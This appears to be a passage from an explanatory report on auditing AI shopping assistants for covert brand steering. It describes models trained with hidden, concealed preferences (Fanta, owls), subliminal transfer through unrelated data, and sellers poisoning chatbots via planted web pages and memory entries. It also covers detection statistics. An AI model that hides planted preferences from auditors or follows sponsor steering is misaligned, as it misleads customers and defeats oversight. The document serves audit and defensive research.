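These numbers are invented, but measurements on a model with a planted preference for owls fit the explanation. The eight strongest components of the change contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total change. The cartridge's size also affected how much it amplified the preference. Among cartridges equivalent to 4 to 64 tokens of text, the 16-token one amplified it most. Smaller cartridges couldn't hold all of the preference, and larger ones started to copy what was hiding it.

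### How well it found Fanta

Talaei and colleagues planted the preference by first giving Llama 3.2 3B a system prompt telling it to answer "Fanta" when asked for its favourite soda. They then trained a copy without that prompt to match the prompted model's probabilities, using only exercises in continuing number sequences. They stopped training when the copy named Fanta in half of its answers about favourite sodas but almost never on other subjects.

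Two agents then searched for the preference without being given the topic. One was Petri, an open-source auditing agent, with instructions rewritten for this task, and the other was the agent from AuditBench. The table shows the share of sessions in which each agent named the planted preference.

| Model questioned | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
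| Suspected model | 33% | 17% | 37% | 13% |
| Base with cartridge | 100% | 67% | 70% | 30% |
| Base with a larger add-on (LoRA) | 47% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Base fully retrained to imitate | 47% | 40% | 17% | 11% |

The larger add-on and the full retraining picked up the Fanta preference about as well as the cartridge did, but they also seem to have copied the concealment of that preference. The method still worked after some further training. After an owl model had learned to solve school maths problems, Petri with the cartridge still named owls in 28 of 30 sessions. Results were weaker on Qwen3-4B, where the cartridge raised Petri's success from 8% to 47% for Fanta and from 12% to 40% for owls.

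The test suits the method unusually well because Talaei and colleagues planted the preference by imitating a system prompt, and a cartridge acts on the model much as a system prompt does. They acknowledge that a preference from poisoned data or direct changes to the parameters may be spread too widely for a small cartridge to pick up. The models are also tiny by commercial standards, at 3 and 4 billion parameters.

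A simpler search might have caught this model too. It named Fanta in half of its answers about favourite sodas, and soda was one of the 42 categories in Parikh's brand survey. An auditor with both versions of the model could have asked each a similar list of questions and compared the answers. Talaei and colleagues didn't test this. Their method should be most useful for topics that no existing list covers.

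### False alarms on clean models

Talaei and colleagues report no sessions with a clean model, so the false positive rate of Distill to Detect is unknown. False positives are a particular concern because Petri was told that the model had a planted preference and that it should name it, so it may well name one even when the model is clean. AuditBench's agent was told only that the model might have a hidden behaviour, which may partly explain its lower success rates.

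In about 25% of sessions, the agent wrongly concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. If each of 30 independent sessions has a 25% chance of producing that conclusion, at least one will almost certainly do so. Talaei and colleagues therefore count the sessions in which the agent names the same preference. Fanta stands out clearly at 100%, but its 33% before the cartridge is hard to distinguish from nuclear energy's 25%.

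Lamerton and Roger tested clean models, and their fixed prompts produced no false alarms once a person had checked the answers. Petri did worse, even though its instructions included both the politician and the condition. It got loyal-looking answers from the smallest untrained model in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. There were only 20 conversations with each, but an auditor relying on them would have suspected the untrained model.

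To measure the false positive rate of Distill to Detect, researchers would have to run it on many clean models that have had ordinary further training. Such training also changes brand preferences, and the cartridge amplifies any consistent difference from the base model. If 20 clean models produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If 5% of audited models are steered, 90% precision requires a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 600 clean models with no false alarms.

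### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

In the experiment above, an auditor who searched the training data for praise of Fanta would have found only number sequences.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything else. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student can then start naming cats as its favourite animal, although it never saw the teacher's system prompt.

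Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. If the student and teacher start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. That movement can transfer part of the teacher's preference to the student.

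Preferences can pass between models through ordinary prose as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested training a student model on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference, so filtering out all praise of dolphins would have made little difference.

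However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on. Talaei and colleagues also trained all the parameters but still transferred the Fanta preference, probably because their student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain much more information than the numbers alone.

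A clean dataset therefore doesn't rule out a trained preference, especially if an earlier model from the same family wrote the data. Even removing the unlabelled sponsored answers that worried Wu and Bao might not be enough if the steered model that wrote them also wrote the rest. The auditor should find out which model produced the data and test that model too.

Searching the training data can still catch cruder methods. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate 100 random training conversations from each of several data mixtures. When 12.5% of the data was planted, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. The sample would have contained about 12 planted conversations, so fewer than half of them got the highest rating. When 3.125% was planted, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was planted. The planted conversations encouraged things like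 political violence, and a friendly remark about a soft drink would be much harder to notice.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor with access only to the public product usually can't add to the system prompt the way AuditBench's agent could, so AuditBench's 35.5% figure is probably too optimistic for her.

With an API, an auditor can write her own system prompt, which is closer to the conditions in AuditBench. The tool that reached 58.0% also needs plain-text continuation, which commercial chat services often don't offer.

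If she can also get **next-word probabilities and the base version**, she can compare the two models directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary web text and calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where *ℓ* is the score, before conversion to a probability, that a model gives to the word *v* after the text *x*. At each of about 30,000 positions they list the 100 words whose scores rose most, then count which words appear on the most lists. No extra training is necessary.

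Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what the systems that grade AI answers prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. The top words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs to match the words against. An auditor without that list would learn very little from some of the matches, such as "Tech" and "math". A brand name would be a clearer clue, although they didn't test one.

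Distill to Detect needs similar access to the suspected model, but the auditor also needs the base model's weights (its parameters) to train the cartridge.

With **the weights of the suspected model**, she can retrain it. Kane and colleagues train a small share of the parameters, typically 3–25%, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more easily. Their measure is

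$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a small share}}{\text{behaviour score after training all}}$$

One Qwen model was known to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from a clean one, though the researchers had picked models whose behaviour was already fairly clear. They have not established its false positive or false negative rate. The method also needs examples, so an auditor would have to prepare a set for every brand she wanted to check, which makes it better suited to testing a shortlist than to finding an unknown brand.

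A developer who still has a suspected teacher model can also compare several models trained on its output. Egan and colleagues have the teacher write datasets for several different tasks and train a fresh copy of the base model on each. They then look for the change that all the copies share, giving less weight to changes that vary from task to task. This method recovered planted animal preferences without any information about the animal. But the calculation always returns some shared change, even when there is no hidden preference, so someone has to strengthen that change in the model and observe the effect.

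| Access | Search methods it adds | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Broad scans, comparison with a panel | No score on planted brand preferences |
| API | Own system prompts, investigating agents | No false positive rate in AuditBench |
| Probabilities and base version | Diff Mining; Distill to Detect if the base's weights are available | Few brand tests, none on clean models for Distill to Detect |
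| Weights of the suspected model | Retraining, inspection of activations | Unknown error rates for brands |

More access to a model doesn't guarantee a better search. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed a model's internal activations did worse than the best tools that used only its text. On models trained more strongly not to admit their hidden behavior, they did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. The weights also don't contain the operator's system prompt, so an auditor who examined only the weights could clear a model that a shop was steering with a one-sentence instruction in that prompt.

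Outsiders seldom get the weights of a commercial chatbot like ChatGPT, so Distill to Detect is more practical for a company that hires a contractor to adapt an open-weight model. The company can usually download the original and compare it with the adapted version. If "Fanta" turns up in the comparison, the company can ask both versions new questions about soft drinks and count how often each recommends Fanta.

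## Turning flags into findings

Suppose auditors test 1,000 shopping assistants, of which 20 are steered. Their test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 16 of the 20 steered assistants and 49 of the 980 others. Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, a precision of about 25%, so an auditor who accused every flagged operator would be wrong about three times out of four.

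Precision is low because there are 49 unsteered assistants for every steered one. Weaker tests do far worse. The average text classifier in the meta-analysis of lie detection was 74.4% accurate. If a wording test were right that often for both steered and unsteered assistants, then among 1,000 assistants it would flag 15 steered and 251 unsteered ones, a precision of under 6%.

The same two tests look very different at other base rates.

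| Share of assistants truly steered | Precision, 80% sensitivity and 5% false positives | Precision, right 74.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 1% |
| 2% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 80% | 42% |
| 50% | 94% | 74% |

Since the real base rate is unknown, an auditor should report precision for several possible ones. She may be able to raise the base rate, and therefore precision, by choosing which assistants to audit. Assistants that customers have complained about, or whose operators sell advertising to the brands they recommend, are probably steered more often than assistants picked at random, though nobody has measured by how much.

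### Why a second test may not help

One remedy is to test the 65 flagged assistants again. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it flags about 13 of the 16 steered assistants and two or three of the 49 others, raising precision from 25% to about 84%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any test, the odds that an assistant is steered are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 16 times as likely for a steered assistant as for an unsteered one (80% divided by 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 16:

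$$\frac{1}{49} \times 16 \times 16 = \frac{256}{49} \approx 5.2$$

Odds of 5.2 to 1 are a probability of 84%. However, combining the two tests lowers sensitivity, and together they catch only 64% of the steered assistants.

Two tests are independent here if an unsteered assistant that fails the first is no more likely than any other unsteered assistant to fail the second. Collecting fresh answers achieves this only for flags caused by sampling luck. Suppose an assistant runs on a model that, even without steering, recommends Brand H more often than other models do. Its panel score will be high this week and next. If the auditor switches to counting caveats about rival brands but compares them with the same panel, she may well flag the assistant again, since a model that recommends Brand H more often probably also describes it more favorably. Neither comparison with the panel can distinguish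 this innocent preference from a paid one.

The next table shows how quickly this makes the second test less useful. It assumes that the second test repeats every false flag caused by an innocent preference and 5% of the other false flags, and still catches 80% of the steered assistants.

| Share of the 49 false flags caused by an innocent preference | False flags left after the second test | Precision |
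|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 84% |
| A quarter | 14 | 48% |
| Half | 26 | 33% |
| All | 49 | 21% |

In the last row, the second test has made matters worse, because it removed three steered assistants from the list and no innocent ones.

After a high panel score, a useful second test compares the model with a reference that shares its innocent preferences, so that they cancel out. The best reference is the same model without the operator's system prompt, although passing this test is evidence only against steering by the operator.

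The merit standard is not fully independent of the panel, because a model with an unusually strong preference for famous brands could both stand out from the panel and recommend the famous brand when it costs more.

The auditor can measure the overlap by running both tests on models she believes to be clean. If the tests are independent, about 0.25% of those models (5% of 5%) should get both flags. If 3% get both flags, the precision of a double flag at a 2% base rate is 30% instead of 84%.

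### How often review platforms remove genuine reviews

Review platforms have been making this kind of decision for years, on hundreds of millions of reviews. Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews that broke its Maps rules, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026). TechInformed reported that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically. These counts include any genuine reviews removed by mistake, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

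Someone has to check a random sample of removals to learn how many are wrong. The closest example for reviews is in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), for January to June 2025. The Digital Services Act is the EU law that makes large platforms publish moderation figures and lets users contest decisions. People at Google checked a random sample of Maps contributions and agreed with 88% of the automated decisions (95% interval 81% to 92%). Agreement was highest for Greek and Norwegian (94%) and lowest for Maltese (72%).

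That figure covers photos and edits as well as reviews, and it counts wrongful removals and missed violations together. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contributions break the rules. At 88% accuracy, the system makes 120 wrong decisions. If these are all missed violations, it removed no genuine contributions, but if they are all wrongful removals, it removed 15% of the genuine contributions, and more than a third of its removals were mistakes.

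For reviews of apps on Google Play, the same document gives a precision of at least 90% when Google launched the automated model, so up to one removal in ten could have been wrong. Google doesn't explain how it measured precision, and the rules cover hate speech as well as spam, which may be easier to recognise than a paid review.

Most other published figures come from appeals. In the same six months, Google reversed 1,301,179 of its Maps decisions after complaints and upheld 814,957. It therefore reversed 61% of the decisions it reviewed after complaints, but those reversals equal only about 3% of the 43 million actions it took on Maps on its own initiative. As an estimate of the error rate, 61% is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, and 3% is probably too low, because many people with a good case never do. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA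 Content Moderation Transparency*, makes the same objection to estimating precision from successful appeals and adds that some groups of users are more ready to appeal than others. Google also allows appeals only for certain violations and accounts, according to its help page *Appeal Maps user-generated content policy enforcement actions*.

Low appeal figures can mislead in the same way. Google changed only 0.26% of its fully automated removals of allegedly defamatory local reviews after an appeal. But it received 930,825 defamation notices about Maps in six months, and a customer whose bad review of a dentist disappears may not bother to appeal. Independent bodies fully reversed Google's decision in 46 of the 58 Maps disputes they decided on their merits, but these cases are too few, and too carefully chosen by the people complaining, for us to infer much about ordinary removals.

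| Platform | Published figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 88% of automated decisions correct | Measured on a random sample of all contributions |
| Google Play reviews | Precision of at least 90% at launch | Measured, method not given |
| Google Maps | 61% of decided complaints reversed | Appeals |
| Google, defamation removals of reviews | 0.26% changed | Appeals |
| Amazon | 67.1% of 427,067 complaints reversed | Appeals, all kinds of content |
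| Large platforms in the EU | 30% of 165 million appealed decisions reversed | Appeals, all kinds of content |
| Yelp | 17% of 2025 reviews not recommended | Count |
| Trustpilot | 4.5 million fake reviews removed in 2024 | Count |

The Amazon figure is for the second half of 2025 and comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Maynard suspects that many of the marketplaces' reversals restore product listings. The 30% comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Better numbers may become available, since Maynard's *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* reports that, from the second half of 2025, the EU asks platforms to report the precision and sensitivity of their automated tools on its standard form. The platforms still calculate these figures themselves, under their own definitions and without an outside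 check.

Businesses that lose reviews complain about a lack of notice. In a 2026 forum post, *Real customer reviews removed in error*, a company that sells apps for Shopify stores wrote that one app had dropped from 37 reviews to 17 and that the missing reviews came from real customers. Another developer, in *Destroying trust in App Store reviews*, objected that Shopify wanted developers to list the reviews they were appealing without telling them which ones it had removed. These are one side's claims, and a seller who had bought reviews might make them too. But the second complaint is a reason to distrust even low appeal figures, since nobody can appeal a removal they don't know about.

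### Yelp's filter as a stand-in for the truth

Yelp doesn't publish an error rate. Of the about 22 million reviews it received in 2025, its software recommended 70% and didn't recommend 17%, its staff removed 11%, and the reviewers withdrew the rest. The reviews it doesn't recommend stay visible on a separate page, so researchers have often used them as examples of fakes.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, a study of why restaurants cheat, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated filtered reviews as a proxy for fraud. They found more filtered reviews at restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones, and fewer at chains.

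A proxy with many errors can still support a comparison like this if the errors are about equally common in both groups. If the filter hides 10% of genuine reviews at chains and at independent restaurants alike, the mistakes largely cancel out when a researcher compares the two. They don't cancel out if, say, the filter hides a larger share of genuine reviews by customers who have written only one, and such customers prefer independent restaurants. Luca and Zervas partly addressed this with a second dataset, of businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting. This second test didn't rely on the filter, and it supported their main results.

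None of this would justify accusing a reviewer over one filtered review. In *Reviews in Motion*, Amos, Maio and colleagues checked how Yelp classified reviews in 2020 that Mukherjee and colleagues had collected in 2012. Yelp now recommended 41.3% of the reviews it hadn't recommended in 2012, and had stopped recommending only 3.9% of those it had. In a separate set of Chicago reviews, a few changed status as many as five times in eleven months.

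A change of status doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, since Yelp may have learned more about the author. An author's reviews also tend to change status together, and Amos and colleagues could compare only reviews that were still on the site. Still, a label that changes for two in five reviews is poor ground truth, and Amos and colleagues warn other researchers against using it that way. Classifiers trained on Yelp's filter would presumably have had different accuracy figures if researchers had collected the labels in 2020.

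Auditors of chatbots can borrow the group comparison. From the number of flags, they can estimate how many assistants are steered without knowing which ones:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate. With 65 flags among 1,000 assistants, this gives (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The estimate is fragile. Chance variation in the number of flags alone gives a range from about zero to 4%, and if the true false positive rate were 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 0.7%.

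### Setting the threshold

Every calculation so far has used a known sensitivity and false positive rate. In practice, the auditor has to measure both for her own procedure, which she can do in five steps.

1. She collects assistants that she believes to be clean. The easiest way is to build them from open-weight models with ordinary shop prompts, including harmless ones such as "be decisive". As with the panel, they should come from many developers.
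2. She makes planted-bias versions of some of them, with weak and strong preferences, some written into the system prompt and some trained into the model.
3. She runs the whole audit on every assistant, from sending the requests to extracting the brands and calculating the score. Whoever runs it shouldn't know which assistants have a planted preference.
4. She works out the sensitivity and false positive rate at several thresholds, chooses one, and writes it down before she tests any real assistant.
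5. She repeats the audit with fresh prompts, and preferably with models she hasn't used before, to see whether the error rates hold.

The last step matters because the best of several thresholds will have performed well partly by luck. If one clean model happened to score 3.4 on the first set of prompts, a threshold of 3.5 would look perfect, but the same model might score 3.6 on the next set and be wrongly flagged.

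The weak point of the first step is that the models are only believed to be clean. If one of them is in fact steered, its high score will raise the threshold and help other steered assistants pass. Models with published training data are the safest choice, but they may have milder brand preferences than the commercial models that shops use, in which case the measured false positive rate will be too low. The measured sensitivity will be too high if planted preferences are easier to find than real ones.

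She also needs a lot of clean models. If the test flags 5 of 100, the estimated false positive rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At a 2% base rate and 80% sensitivity, precision could then be anywhere from 13% to 50%.

### What a mistake costs

Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that an assistant is steered, given all the evidence, accusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false accusation. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed case. Accusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

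$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false accusation}}}{C_{\text{false accusation}} + C_{\text{missed case}}}$$

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, the auditor should accuse only when she is more than 90% sure. If the two are equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

The next table applies this to 1,000 audits with 20 steered assistants. The error rates at each threshold are invented. The cost columns add up both kinds of mistake, counting each false accusation as 1.

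| Score needed for a flag | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90% | 10% | 16% | 100 | 108 | 138 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 25% | 53 | 69 | **129** |
| 3.5 | 60% | 1% | 55% | 18 | **50** | 170 |
| 5.0 | 35% | 0.1% | 88% | **14** | 66 | 261 |

As missed cases become more harmful, the best threshold falls from 5.0 to 2.5. The harm depends on the product. An assistant that steers customers to a slightly worse kettle does little harm to each of them, while one that sends people who are short of money to payday lenders could do a great deal. The auditor might therefore accept more false flags when she tests financial advice.

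The harm from a false flag depends heavily on what happens next. A newspaper that names an innocent company can drive away its customers and may face a lawsuit. If a flag only leads to another round of questions, a mistake costs very little. At the estimated $7.40 per assistant for the headphone test, retesting all 65 flagged assistants would cost about $480.

Two thresholds therefore make sense, a low one for investigating further and a high one for publishing. The auditor should fix both in advance and measure the error rates of the two stages together, on the same models with and without planted bias, because neither stage will catch an error that both make.

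### What an audit that finds nothing can claim

At a 2% base rate, 935 of the 1,000 assistants pass the original test, and 4 of those are steered, so a pass lowers the probability of steering from 2% to 0.4%. This is reassuring mostly because steering was rare to begin with. If the auditor had good reason to put the probability at 50% before the test, a pass would lower it only to 17%.

A pass also means little unless the auditor states how large an effect she could have found. For a single brand tested at the 5% level, the smallest effect that she has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

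$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error}$$

In the headphone case, with 74 requests sent ten times each, the standard error was 2.8 percentage points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 8 points. Scanning 1,000 brands would require a stricter threshold, which would raise the smallest detectable effect to about 14 points. If Brand H's recommendation rate rose by half, from its usual 10% to 15%, most such audits would miss the increase.

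The 8-point figure describes the design of the test, and she can calculate it from a pilot before the main test. Once she has the results, the confidence interval is more informative. Suppose the assistant recommends Brand H one point more often than the reference does. With the same standard error, the 95% interval runs from −4.5 to 6.5 points. She can report that she found no significant difference and that a rise of more than about 6 points is unlikely, but not that the assistant is unsteered, because a rise of 4 points fits her data quite well.

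To make the stronger claim that any steering is too small to matter, the auditor first has to decide how much steering would matter. If she chooses 3 points, the whole interval has to lie below 3. To have an 80% chance of getting such an interval when there is no steering, she needs about 500 different requests instead of 74.

Her conclusion should also be as specific as the claim she set out to test, because an average can hide steering that affects only some customers. If the site promotes Brand H only to people who mention travel, and they send one request in ten, a 40-point rise for them is only a 4-point rise overall. An audit with a smallest detectable effect of 8 points would probably miss it.

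## Tracing a preference to its source

The headphone auditor has now confirmed that the comparison site's assistant favors Brand H. The assistant recommends it in 19% of answers, and the same model recommends it in 10% when she calls it through its API without the site's system prompt. The preference could come from the developer's training, the operator's system prompt, an advertisement in the model's context, or content that a seller planted on the web.

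An auditor can begin by separating what a model learned in training from the material it gathers while answering, as Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, advises in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Beijing Youth Daily's investigation of the trade in planted content. To do this, the auditor can change one part of the system at a time and check whether Brand H's share changes with it.

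Tracing a preference takes more data than finding it, because the auditor also has to show that some possible sources make little difference. Her original 74 requests left a margin of error of 5.5 points, which could hide most of a 9-point effect. With 500 requests, the margin would fall to 2.1 points if results varied as much from one request to another.

### The public product against the plain API

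She sends each request to the site's assistant and, almost at the same moment, to the model that the site says it uses, with no system prompt and web search off. If Brand H does better on the site, the likely cause is something the site adds, such as a system prompt, advertising text, a product database or extra training. The developer's training is a less likely cause, because the assistant and the model share it.

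She can't tell from the comparison which addition is responsible, or whether the site runs a different version of the model. If Brand H does equally well on both sides, any preference probably comes from the model itself and may be unintended.

Public chatbots also differ from their APIs for reasons unrelated to advertising. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching API models. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of how readily it sides with the user. For five of the systems, adding system prompts found online to the API requests reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those prompts may be incomplete or out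 of date, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chat products can also have moderation filters that change the output.

These tests measured accuracy and flattery, but brand recommendations could easily differ in the same way. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap between the site and the API for every headphone brand. If Brand H gains 9 points on the site and no other brand gains more than 2, a general difference between the two is a poor explanation for Brand H's gain.

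### Web search on and off

A preference that appears only with web search on probably comes from the pages the model reads. Those pages may contain planted promotion or honest praise, or the search system may favour a sponsor's pages. Comparing results with search on and off can't distinguish between these causes. If the preference remains with search off, the model can recommend Brand H without reading those pages, but it may have learned the preference from planted content in training.

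A shopping site may not let users turn search off. Wang and colleagues had this problem with Gemini, so they added a line to the prompt asking it not to search. The headphone auditor can do the same, and should add the line to the API requests too. She should also check the answers for citations in case the assistant searches anyway.

Alternatively, she can switch search on and off through the API, but the search there may find different pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Asus more often than its public website did, and technology magazines less often. An API test could therefore overstate the influence of Brand H's own web pages.

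### Replacing the retrieved pages

Qiu and Mei separate the choice of pages from what the model does with them. Leaving out the user's preferences, their formula is

$$P(x \mid q, s) = \sum_{D} P(x \mid D, q)\,P(D \mid q, s)$$

Here *x* is the product, *q* is the question and *D* is the set of pages the system retrieves. The search score *s* can include a bonus for advertisers. A site could therefore steer its customers entirely through the choice of pages, *P*(*D* | *q*, *s*), while the model summarises those pages fairly.

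To test the pages, the auditor saves those that the assistant cites and gives their text to the plain model with search off. She then replaces the pages that favour Brand H with similar pages about other headphones and repeats the requests. She replaces the pages instead of removing them because removal would also give the model less to read. If Brand H's share falls, the pages she replaced cause at least part of the preference.

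She still won't know whether a seller planted the pages, an independent reviewer liked the headphones, or the operator chose pages that suit a sponsor. Running the same requests through other search tools may help. If the site keeps retrieving obscure pages about Brand H that other tools rank low, she has reason to suspect its search. But Qiu and Mei point out that detecting biased retrieval would require access to the search index or ranking scores, which outsiders usually can't get.

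If replacing the cited pages doesn't change the answer, the preference may still come from the web, because an assistant cites only a few of the pages it finds. Using ChatGPT's API, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that a search returned 37 pages on average and the answer cited 3. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the other 34 affected the answer.

### The current version against an earlier one

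An auditor who has saved old answers can check when the preference began. Some API models have a date in their name, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, and should stay the same, whereas gpt-5.3-chat-latest presumably changes. If Brand H's share rises on the site but not in a dated API model, the change probably happened at the site or on the web.

If Brand H does better in a newer dated version of a model than in an older one, with search off and no system prompt, the developer's training is the likely cause, though the change may be innocent. This comparison misses any preference that predates both versions.

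A change in the public product is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether it comes from a new version of the model, revised instructions or another component. The date of the change is still useful, because the auditor can compare it with the start of an advertising campaign or ask the operator what changed that week.

### What a request for a table can diagnose

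Changing the user's request takes less effort than any of these comparisons. In the flight test, Maier and colleagues left the sponsorship line in the system prompt and added one of four short requests to the customer's message. They tested each request 100 times on each of twelve models.

| Added request | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
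| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the request also included a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that rule was nearly as effective without a table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without the rule, so their study can't show how much the table contributed.

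The result rules out one innocent explanation, that the models recommended a flight at twice the price because they were bad at comparing prices. They nearly always found the cheaper flight when the customer asked for it.

The study provides much less evidence about where a preference comes from. Every trial had a sponsorship line in the system prompt, so the study didn't test how a preference from training would respond to a request for the cheapest product. Such a preference might also disappear. A discount of about 7% overcame the innocent preference for famous skincare brands that Chu and Hou measured.

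The auditor can ask for a neutral table of headphones without giving a rule for choosing. She can also tell both the site's assistant and the plain API to ignore any instruction to favour particular brands. If Brand H's share then falls only on the site, a system prompt or advertisement becomes a more likely cause, because the plain API has no such instruction to ignore. But the request could also weaken a preference the site trained into its own copy of the model.

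Even if asking for independent advice doesn't change a model's recommendations, the system prompt may still be the source of its preference. When Maier and colleagues asked for an independent adviser, Gemma 4 E4B recommended the sponsored flight in 46% of trials, compared with 45% without the request. The sponsorship line was in its system prompt in both cases.

### How sellers have influenced assistants

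Of the four causes, planted content has the best public evidence in assistants that people use. On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how an operator had published many invented reviews and rankings for a fitness tracker that didn't exist. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, two chatbots that the programme didn't name then ranked the tracker among their top choices. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) described the result as advertising that users didn't know they were getting.

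The trade continued after the broadcast, and in June Beijing Youth Daily found companies offering similar services under names such as "source management". Many of their clients were smaller brands that couldn't afford advertising on large platforms. To prove the service works, a provider asks a chatbot about the product before and after the campaign. An auditor makes the same comparison on a larger scale.

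The practice isn't limited to China. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers flooded a Reddit forum for "biohackers" with posts to influence the two services. A BBC journalist tried it with a web page that falsely named him the best hot dog eater among technology reporters. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

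Planted content often fails, though. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited an invented concept within a week, but the posts on other topics mostly had no such success. Planted pages about an invented concept or fitness tracker have no honest pages to compete with, while pages promoting Brand H would have to compete with thousands of headphone reviews. Planted content can still work in an established market. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera.

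Sellers have also tried to put promotion into assistants' stored memory, where it could affect a user's later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Microsoft didn't report how many attempts succeeded. Their effectiveness varied between assistants, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

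Fresh sessions won't reveal such promotion, so if a customer complains, the auditor should ask the customer to look through the assistant's saved memories, which most assistants let users view and delete. The auditor can then repeat the request in that account with memory on and off. If the answers differ, that suggests something in the memory is responsible, though it may only be a record that the customer once said she liked Brand H.

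Planted pages could affect several companies' assistants at once, but they could also create a preference in only one, because assistants can cite different sites. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, for the same shopping question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the web domains they cited, and in 76.7% of comparisons they shared none.

### The result for Brand H

Suppose the headphone auditor runs all these comparisons with 500 requests, and a colleague sent the original 74 requests to the site in March and saved the answers.

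| Comparison | Brand H's share | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Site's assistant / plain API, search off | 19% / 10% | 9 (6.9 to 11.1) |
| Plain API, search on / search off | 11% / 10% | 1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Plain API with the assistant's cited pages / with Brand H's pages replaced | 12% / 11% | 1 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| Site's assistant now / in March (74 requests) | 19% / 11% | 8 (2.5 to 13.5) |
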